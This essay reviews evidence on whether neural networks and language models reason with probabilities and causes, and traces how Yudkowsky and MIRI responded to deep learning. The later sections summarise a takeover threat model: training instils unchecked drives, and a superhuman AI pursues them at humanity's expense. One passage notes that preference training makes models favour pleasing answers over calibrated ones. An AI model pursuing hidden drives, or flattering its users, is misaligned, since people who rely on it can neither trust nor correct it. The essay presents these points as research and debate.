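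Recent work gives little reason to think that full Bayesian inference is worth the extra computation for large networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) compares a Bayesian neural network of this kind with an ensemble on small data sets. The Bayesian network's average error was lower for the age of abalone (2.05 against 2.12) and higher for the fuel consumption of cars (2.39 against 2.26), but both differences were smaller than the variation between trials. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) describes inference over the whole posterior as requiring substantially more computation than ensembles. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) shows that careful sampling can be used to choose between network designs by how well each predicts the data, but the networks in that test had two layers of 16 units.

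Full Bayesian inference is more practical when a scientist's model has few unknown parameters. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) reviews amortized inference for such models. In this method, a trained network approximates the posterior for each new data set in a single pass.

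## Do today's neural networks reason with probabilities and causes?

Neural networks replaced graphical models in speech, vision and text, although nobody had programmed Bayes's rule into them. Yudkowsky's claim about Bayes-structure implies that they must still do something like it. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, he extends the claim to every part of a mind that helps it find the truth, but allows that the structure may be visible only when that part is viewed together with the parts around it. The essay describes no experiment that could check this. Researchers have since trained networks on problems with known Bayesian answers, searched their activations for probabilities, and looked for cases where language models break the rules of probability.

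### What would count as support

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3. Someone draws a coin and gets heads, heads, tails. The first kind produces this sequence with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 and the second with probability 2/27, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of the first kind. The probability of heads on the next toss is

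2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

A network might output 5/9 without having weighed two hypotheses. Out of 162 such coins, about 18 will begin with heads, heads, tails, and about 10 of those will land heads next, so a program that only counted what followed each sequence would also get 5/9.

Training pushes networks towards Bayesian predictions. Language models are trained on the logarithmic score, so they do best on average when they assign each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text, which is the Bayesian prediction. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set out the proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. It applies to every architecture, but it assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent those probabilities.

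Agreement with Bayes in familiar cases is weak support for Yudkowsky's claim, since any good enough predictor would show it. Stronger evidence would be a network that gave Bayesian answers to problems too numerous to memorise, or one whose activations contained posterior probabilities it did not need for its next output. The best evidence would come from changing those probabilities inside the network and seeing the output change as Bayes's rule predicts. It is harder to define what would count as evidence against the claim, because it is vague and an occasional wrong probability doesn't refute it.

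### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains it as the inference of a latent variable.

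They imagined that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", in which a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a network has to infer the concept from the words so far. The examples in a prompt then act as evidence about the concept:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt)

Prompts, however, look unlike ordinary documents. A biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples may count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible as examples accumulate, if the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence at the joins. Suppose each example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival, while each join favours the rival by 1.5 to 1. The odds for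 the right concept then grow by a factor of 4/3 per example and, starting from even, reach about 18 to 1 after ten. If the joins favoured the rival by more than 2 to 1, each further example would lower the odds for the right concept.

The theorem assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, so it describes an ideal predictor rather than GPT-3. Xie and colleagues also tested real networks by training small ones on about 10 million tokens (the pieces a language model divides text into). The tokens were generated from five artificial concepts, each a hidden Markov model. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a four-layer transformer was right 60% of the time and a 16-layer transformer was right 85% of the time. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step while keeping a running memory, was right 96% of the time.

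In-context learning disappeared when the training data had only one concept, which fits the theory, because such a network never had to infer anything. It also failed on concepts that were not in the training data, as inference over a fixed list of hypotheses would. The theory is therefore a better explanation of selecting a known task than of learning a new one. It fits less well with the finding that rearranging the same four examples changed the accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the examples were independent and their order carried no information.

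### Problems too numerous to memorise

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra built tasks that a network could not solve by recall. In one, a secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network is given some of the pairs before it predicts the next output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many to memorize. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so Bayes's rule gives each of them a probability of 20%. On 2,000 new codes, the uncertainty in a small transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. A network of the same size without attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a transformer use information from the others, was off by 1.85 bits.

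In another task, each sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model, and the transformer received that model's probabilities at the start. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50, with no jump at step 20, which suggests that the transformer had learned a way of updating that works at any step. When the researchers switched off attention in the top two layers, the transformer still did well at 20 steps but was off by 1.79 bits at 50.

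Agarwal and colleagues' tests are too small and too mixed to support their conclusion that transformers lead in reasoning because they can perform every operation that such inference requires. In a comparison of similar-sized networks, Mamba, a design without attention, had about half the transformer's error on hidden Markov models (0.024 bits against 0.049), though it was slower to learn to look up stored pairs. LSTMs failed on hidden Markov models here, where networks had to apply a new set of probabilities at every step. They had beaten transformers on the task of Xie and colleagues, which was to recognise one of five familiar models.

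A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), offers a conjecture about why training produces this behaviour. The attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each position, would act like the fractional counts in the EM algorithm, and training would adjust the information stored at each position to suit the positions that use it.

### A network with a chosen prior

These were toy problems, but one network trained in the same way is now in wide use. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, which fills in missing entries in a column of a table, such as whether each patient in a hospital's records has a certain disease. The researchers wrote a program that draws a random causal graph, connects the variables with random functions, adds noise and outputs a table. They generated about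 100 million such tables, hid part of one column in each, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden entries. The trained network can then predict the missing entries in a new table in a single pass, with no further training.

The best possible network for this job would make the Bayesian prediction under the prior defined by the table-generating program, and TabPFN approximates that prediction. TabPFN's makers state their assumptions in a program, as a user of Church would, but they train a network by gradient descent instead of running a general inference algorithm.

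Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each data set got 1 and the worst got 0. At sorting rows into categories, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the strongest rival, averaged 0.752. With four hours of tuning for each method, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. CatBoost combines many decision trees, and methods of this type had led the field for twenty years. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents the current version, which accepts a million rows and ranks first on seven benchmarks.

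The quality of the network's answers depends on how well its prior matches the world. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) makes this point and cites a proof that the architecture's symmetries do not guarantee sound Bayesian behaviour on other kinds of data. In the Prior Labs tests, conventional networks tuned for each data set did better on very large tables and on some tables whose test rows came from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Learning from causal models does not necessarily enable TabPFN to answer causal questions, because predicting one column from the others is association, the first of Pearl's three levels.

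### Beliefs inside the network

None of this shows whether the network represents a posterior. A simple example shows how researchers could look for one. A machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the next digit will be random and the one after it will be 0. An observer who sees "10" instead thinks the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and gives the digit after that a 25% chance of being 0. Both observers give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but they have different beliefs about the state of the machine. A network that stored only its prediction for the next digit could not distinguish these beliefs.

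In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the output of a hidden Markov model with three states. The network never received the states themselves. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. For this model, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear formula to turn the network's 64 internal numbers into these three probabilities, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the formula again, the points no longer formed the fractal.

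The second process Shai and colleagues tested generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal states, while differences in next-digit predictions explained only 31%. This was good evidence that the transformer kept more information about the hidden state than it needed to predict the next digit.

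Large language models trained on ordinary text show something similar. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly invented. Late in each string, linear formulas recovered the ideal beliefs from the activations, explaining between 83% and 99% of the variation at the best layer. When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that carried the belief, the predictions moved towards those that the substituted belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect.

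The experiment comes close to the best possible evidence, but it has gaps. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models already predicted well. The models' output was also less impressive than their activations. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks at only the last three to five letters. Since the next prediction can be computed from the belief, overwriting either one partly overwrites the other. The researchers could change the rest of the belief separately and see the effect in later layers, but could not establish whether that part affects predictions further ahead.

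The results are weaker for natural language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on readable text with a hidden variable that had eight states. The network's activations contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for such patterns in a language model with no planted variable. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Nobody knows the true hidden variables of ordinary text, so researchers cannot say how many patterns they should have found.

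### Where language models break the rules

A Bayesian cannot learn about a coin by imagining tosses. Take the earlier case, where the probability of heads was 5/9. Someone who imagines the next toss will imagine heads 5/9 of the time and raise her estimate for the following toss to 3/5. The other 4/9 of the time she will imagine tails and lower it to 1/2. On average her estimate stays where it was:

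5/9 × 3/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 5/9

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models have it. They gave each model 50 coin tosses and had it generate more. Most models passed over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted over 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of patients described in words. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

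Falck and colleagues falsified a narrower claim, that the models treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant. A language model always defines a consistent distribution over whole sequences, because it generates text by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was wearing down would also fail the test. But the order of patients in a medical trial is irrelevant, and Falck and colleagues rightly warn against letting a language model fill in missing patients. Networks like TabPFN do better on this test. According to *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), they become slightly too confident over the first few imagined steps and then stay level.

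A related test avoids the problem of order. A good reasoner can't expect in advance to become more confident of what she already believes, because if she could, she should be more confident now. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this principle to language models by measuring how well a model's starting opinion predicts which way that opinion will move as the model reasons. A Bayesian's starting opinion would predict this no better than chance.

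Later training can make a model less well calibrated. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points after training on text alone and 7.4 points after further training on human preferences. This can happen because preference training rewards answers that people like rather than accurate probabilities. If answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that always gives A is right 60% of the time, while one that gives A in 60% of cases and B in the rest is right 52% of the time, so training pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%.

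Preference training distorted the probabilities of models' answers without erasing what the models could report about their own reliability. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic largely restored the calibration of one such model by flattening all its probabilities by the same factor. A year later Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence such models stated in words was often better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers.

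### Current models

Consistency has since improved, at least in the best models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a report comes from a source that may be careful or careless. If a model assigns a 70% probability to the source being careful, and a 90% probability to the report being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless, it should give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the report with the calculated one. The table gives the gaps in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

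| Model | Gap between direct and calculated answer | Gap between direct answer and truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

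The models did almost perfectly on artificial problems that stated every number. They had more trouble with claims that had several linked parts, especially when the prompt used phrases like "most sources are careful". Longer reasoning did not make a model more consistent. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from conflicting beliefs. GLM's inconsistency was mostly instability, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. Consistent answers could still be wrong, as the third column shows, but within every model the less consistent answers tended to be less accurate.

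Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models revise their beliefs over a series of experiments. They invented protein classes with made-up names and random properties so that the models could not rely on anything they had read. A model had to choose measurements and identify the protein's class. Without written reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes's rule. Reasoning models calculated exact posteriors where a formula existed and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that had no formula.

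These models literally do Bayesian inference, because they write out the steps or program them. This is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence about Bayes-structure, which was supposed to underlie all successful thinking, including the quick answers on which the same models did poorly. Similarly, a person who can apply Bayes's rule on paper may still misjudge the mammogram problem when answering quickly.

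Some agreement with Bayes's rule is also weak evidence of probabilistic reasoning. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model roughly matched the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in more than 95% of cases, both models had treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses. Bayes's rule then gives the other hypothesis a probability of 100% whatever the prior was, so the models needed to do almost no weighing of priors against evidence.

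### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

Pearl had argued that human-level AI would need causal models, while reinforcement learning was producing agents that coped with new tasks without being given one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture and training.

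The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent bets on whether a pavement will be wet or dry, and an observer wants to find p, the probability that it gets wet if someone turns on a sprinkler. The observer places the agent in a series of altered environments, each with a different value of q. In each, there is a probability q that someone soaks the pavement with a hose; otherwise, they just turn on the sprinkler. A good agent bets on "wet" as soon as q + (1 − q)p is more than 1/2. If the agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 3/8, p must be 1/5. By repeating this with other interventions, the observer can find out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

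The assumptions are demanding. The changes must include interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of them, and the agent must do nearly as well as possible under all of these. The best action must depend on the circumstances, because otherwise the agent could always do the same thing, and its behavior would reveal nothing. In the original version, the agent's decision must also not affect the variables that determine its reward, so the theorem covers betting on the weather but not steering a ship. If the agent makes small mistakes, the observer recovers an approximate model.

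A successor, *General agents contain world models* (2025), varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It assumes that the agent can see the complete state of a fixed environment and get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves every goal up to a certain length nearly as reliably as possible, an observer can use its choices to estimate how likely each action is to produce each result. Suppose an action works 70% of the time. The observer lets the agent choose between making it work at most r times in 100 attempts and making it work more than r times. A capable agent will switch from the second goal to the first when r passes about 70. Longer goals allow a more exact estimate.

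This result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step, which can act perfectly without such knowledge. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent has a full causal model, because an agent may know the chance of every new state after every action and still be unable to tell whether one variable within the state affects another. *General agents contain world models* suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge, similar to Pearl's levels.

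Both theorems support Pearl's view more strongly than any benchmark could, but they don't settle the question raised by the coin, because an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behavior even if its weights contain no graph. Nobody has shown that a language model is robust enough to meet the theorems' conditions, and the theorems imply nothing about an agent that fails under some of the changes.

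### Causal questions in words

Language models did poorly on the first large tests. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a small causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would help. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Its score was 70% with a prompt that led it through identifying the graph, the type of question and the right formula.

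Another benchmark by Jin's group, Corr2Cause, tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations, much like Yudkowsky's puzzle about weight, exercise and Reddit use. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29%, and the best of 17 models scored 33%. A smaller model trained on examples scored about 95%, but its score fell sharply when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the sentences, because it had mostly learned the style of the questions. In 2024 Haoang Chi and colleagues wrote causal questions about recent news articles, and models that had done well on older benchmarks did much worse on these.

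These scores come from models that are now several generations old. Potash's test from October 2026 includes problems like the one about kidney stones, in which a model must apply Pearl's adjustment formula to a table of counts. All seven models gave almost exact answers, so the arithmetic that GPT-4 failed at in 2023 is no longer an obstacle. But this result rests on only five tables, and each named the variable to adjust for, so the models didn't have to work out which formula the situation needed.

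### Pearl's second thoughts

Pearl's attitude to language models has also changed. In 2018 he placed all of deep learning on the level of association. In a September 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, he explained that the limits he had proved do not apply to language models in the same way, because their training data are more than observations. People who already had causal models of the world wrote the text, and a language model can reproduce their conclusions without access to the data behind them.

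This does not contradict his theorem about passive data. A reader can learn from a sentence in an economics textbook whether earthquakes cause recessions or the reverse, but cannot work it out from a list of the years in which each occurred.

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which caused the other. GPT-4 picked the cause with 97% accuracy on a standard collection of pairs, 13 percentage points above the best earlier methods, which analysed the measurements themselves. But it had evidently memorised part of the collection. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in the same year that language models were "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text without being able to derive them.

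Two kinds of evidence suggest this account is incomplete. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate records of an expert who first experimented and then used the results. Once the agents could act for themselves, they experimented on new systems and found causal links that were absent from their training data. Passive training had taught them how to obtain the second-level data that Pearl's theorem requires.

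The other evidence comes from problems with invented content, such as the proteins that Filbry and colleagues made up and the counts in Potash's tables. These details appear in no text, so a model cannot answer by repeating a fact and has to apply a general method to new numbers. The method itself may well come from text, since the training data probably include many explanations of Bayes's rule and Pearl's adjustment formula.

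## How did Yudkowsky and his readers respond as deep learning advanced?

Most of these experiments date from after 2020, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had to decide what to think of neural networks much earlier. In October 2013, a year after the ImageNet contest, Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, discussed MIRI's plans with its staff. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked whether MIRI should mainly think about building its own Friendly AI or should publish research that anyone could use.

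### Theory first

The following year, two MIRI researchers set out the institute's first research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which argued that no amount of testing would make a very capable AI safe. It described a program that used simulated evolution to design an oscillator. The program turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, a solution nobody had thought to rule out.

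They wanted to know what problem an AI solves, and why a particular design can be expected to solve it. The second question could not be answered without working designs, but they thought researchers could start on the first at once. They used chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which examines the whole tree of moves and replies and works backwards from the end. The tree is far too large to search, but his description explains what practical chess programs approximate.

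Soares and Fallenstein also used probability theory as a model. They suggested that because people know what ideal Bayesian inference is, they could ask an AI for better approximations to it. Before anyone understood probability, people could only have asked for good ways to revise their confidence, and could hardly have checked the answer. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers often build things before a theory exists, but argued that in safety-critical work some of the theory has to come first.

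Yudkowsky's decision theory needed probabilities for the results of unfinished calculations, and one line of this research supplied them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a logical inductor, a method that is far too slow to use. It works like a betting market in mathematical statements. A ticket on "the trillionth digit of π is 7" pays a dollar if the statement is proved, and its price is the statement's probability. The prices must be set so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. A ticket on a digit that looks random should then cost about ten cents until someone works the digit out.

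A second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), deals with machine learning directly. It lists eight problems that would arise if systems similar to those of the time became much more capable. One is recognising when the training data are ambiguous. In an old story, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the network learned to measure brightness because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day.

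A Bayesian program could detect the problem. Suppose it initially assigns 50% probability to each of two hypotheses, that the tank's shape determines the right label and that the light does. Both fit every training picture, so both stay at 50%. The program then gives a Soviet tank under clouds a 50% chance of being Soviet, and it can ask a person for the answer. But Taylor and colleagues warned that this works only if the program has a variable for the light, and that finding the right variables is "quite difficult in practice".

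Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that being concerned about superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) did not mean expecting it soon.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after the second game and posted it during the third. He suggested that a game against a superhuman player might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated the essay.

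In an interview from about the same time, Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky called AI "a software problem" and said nobody could predict its arrival from the growth of computing power. He did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience. He also doubted that the brain was literally a Bayesian engine, and guessed that it had "a few excitingly Bayesian cylinders" among many improvised parts.

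AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It learned Go solely by playing against itself and surpassed human players after three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson over "foom", slang for an AI rapidly improving itself. Hanson had expected capable systems to need many components from many companies, but one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design. Hanson replied that one system built around one simple tool was little evidence of how complex a broadly capable AI must be.

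AlphaGo Zero's result favours Yudkowsky's old claim that architecture matters more than accumulated content, at least in Go. It is not evidence for Bayesian networks, his standard example of a good architecture, because the system consisted of a neural network and a tree search.

### The search for another foundation

MIRI had meanwhile started looking for a replacement for gradient descent. Its *2018 Update*, published under the name of MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed to be transparent from the start. The new methods were supposed to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, though not as fast or easy to use. Soares admitted that they would not be classifying images any time soon. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and kept the technical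 details secret.

The update treats capability and safety separately, which the 2008 essays had not always done. Soares wrote that people can reach human-level AI by trial and error without clear concepts of intelligence, since evolution produced human intelligence without any. But evolution selected for genes that spread, and the resulting brains pursue things that were only correlated with spreading genes in the past, so people invented birth control. Soares feared that gradient descent would likewise produce AIs with goals of their own.

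Two years later, the project was no longer MIRI's main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. The work was also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

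Outsiders cannot tell what MIRI tried, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a transparent alternative to gradient descent is possible. Still, the people who most wanted one could not produce it. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that he still thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet", but that it had led to essentially nothing.

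### Conversations and corrections, 2021–2023

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long online conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, asked what new predictions had come from the theory of ideal decision-making behind many of Yudkowsky's claims about future AI. Yudkowsky regarded the theory as a law, like the one that rules out perpetual motion, and thought that people who asked for such predictions had missed how laws of this kind constrain everything. Shah and Yudkowsky revisited that debate in the last conversation of the series.

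Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, who had worked on machine learning at OpenAI, about how AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth trends, and Yudkowsky expected jumps. In November Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. If the report was true, he thought it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. Two weeks earlier he had recorded "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Both men assumed that neural networks were the relevant systems. In another exchange, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

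In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said he had not thought that stacking more layers of transformers would lead all the way to human-level AI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected this approach to go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. In a TED talk that spring, he called AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" and guessed that superhuman AI was zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away.

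### How the lost hope became a warning

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AIs and do not craft them. Engineers write the program that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes the weights or knows what most of them do. The rest of the argument builds on this:

1. Training changes a network according to its outputs. It can instil any drive that leads to good outputs during training, including drives the engineers never intended.
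2. Since nobody understands the weights, nobody can check which drives the network has.
3. Very few of the possible drives would lead a far more capable AI to preserve human life.
4. An AI that powerful would get what it wanted, and people would not survive this.

The second step is the old argument for understanding AI. In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded from it that builders should find a design they could understand. MIRI looked for one and gave up, while companies succeeded without one. The same premise now supports a different conclusion, that builders should stop. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* repeats the book's central claim, which covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI.

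In her review of the book for *Asterisk Magazine*, Clara Collier found it odd that the technology had changed completely since 2008, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She also thought that growing AIs through training might count against the argument, because the most capable ones learn from human text, which contains human values and ways of thinking. Sabien answered that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been important to Yudkowsky's case. In his view, a powerful AI would be hard to make safe even if people understood every part of it, and deep learning had made matters worse. He compared predicting AI to watching a strong chess program play, where it is easier to predict the winner than the moves.

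This explains why the conclusion stayed the same, but it doesn't answer Collier's second point, about whether training on human text instils something close to human values. That is a question about neural networks, and it can't be settled by a general argument about powerful minds. Sabien said the book's online supplement addresses the point at length.

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) had already attacked the comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky often cites people's love of ice cream, which evolution never selected for. Pope replied that a person comes to want ice cream because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits. He argued that someone who never got that reward would not develop the craving, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions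 without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the broader complaint that stories of AI doom can't be proven false. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and wrote the essay to answer critics who say it will destroy the world.

### What did the 2008 essays predict?

Collier wrote that Yudkowsky, like most AI researchers of the time, saw little potential in deep learning, but credited him with admitting the mistake. Many LessWrong readers agree with her about his essays. Others think he rejected only the bad argument that neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. Both sides rely on passages from the same few texts.

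| Passages cited to show that he expected neural networks to fail | Passages cited to show that he rejected only the argument |
|---|---|
| "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." | Thirty years without real AI do not license "any conclusions in particular". |
| Someone builds a huge network like the brain and waits for intelligence. "And nothing happens. Why should it?" | In the same passage: "there is just no law" that two things alike in one way must be alike in another. |
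| It is hard to build a flying machine if one knows only that "somehow birds magically fly". | To someone who praised networks because nobody knew how they worked: "that is not good. It is bad." |
| Copying the brain and simulating evolution would work eventually. He did not say this of neural networks on a supercomputer. | The nightmare is a stock of "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques" that cannot produce a Friendly AI. |

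The last passage on the right, also from 2008, comes from a book chapter on global risks that uses neural networks as an example of a method that had grown more powerful over decades but remained opaque.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims. Yudkowsky never said that a neural network could not be intelligent, and he plainly denied that resemblance to the brain was a good reason to expect it to be. The dispute is about a third claim, that researchers would not reach intelligence by improving networks they did not understand. One reader proposed a Bayesian test of how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write each sentence if he had expected the networks to succeed. By that test, the left column is considerable evidence that he did not expect success, since the mockery goes further than the argument needs. But the nightmare passage would be strange from someone sure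 that neural networks would never amount to much. The texts best fit the reading that he doubted this route would work, did not rule it out, and feared what would happen if it did. He gave no probability or date, so nobody can score his view as a forecast.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders add that he would have kept quiet about a promising but dangerous method. A critic answered that he could have published a coded prediction and revealed its meaning later. If doing so would have raised people's opinion of his foresight, the martingale property implies that not doing so must lower it, at least slightly. Another longtime reader said that nearly everyone on the site who followed neural networks, himself included, had been wrong about the timing. He named Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, as the exception.

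Recollections of later remarks are less useful. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one user recalled Yudkowsky writing on Facebook around 2015 or 2016 that deep learning was not the royal road to human-level AI and that symbolic AI was more likely to succeed. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had dismissed old-style symbolic systems in 2008. In January 2026 the first user looked up the Facebook comments, said they had misremembered important details, and asked readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

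### What other readers did

Some people close to MIRI turned to machine learning early. Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and helped show that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from people comparing about 900 pairs of video clips and choosing the better clip in each. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. At MIRI itself, Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for making advanced machine learning safe, according to the organization.

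Others kept the mathematics of probability but used it to study reasoning and learning, without proposing to build an AI from it. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. Such a reasoner can keep a set of probability distributions and judge each action by its worst case. Suppose she knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 30% and 80%. Jaynes's robot would have to choose a single probability, but she can use the whole range. She values a one-dollar bet on heads at 30 cents and one on tails at 20 cents, and prefers a certain 40 cents to either.

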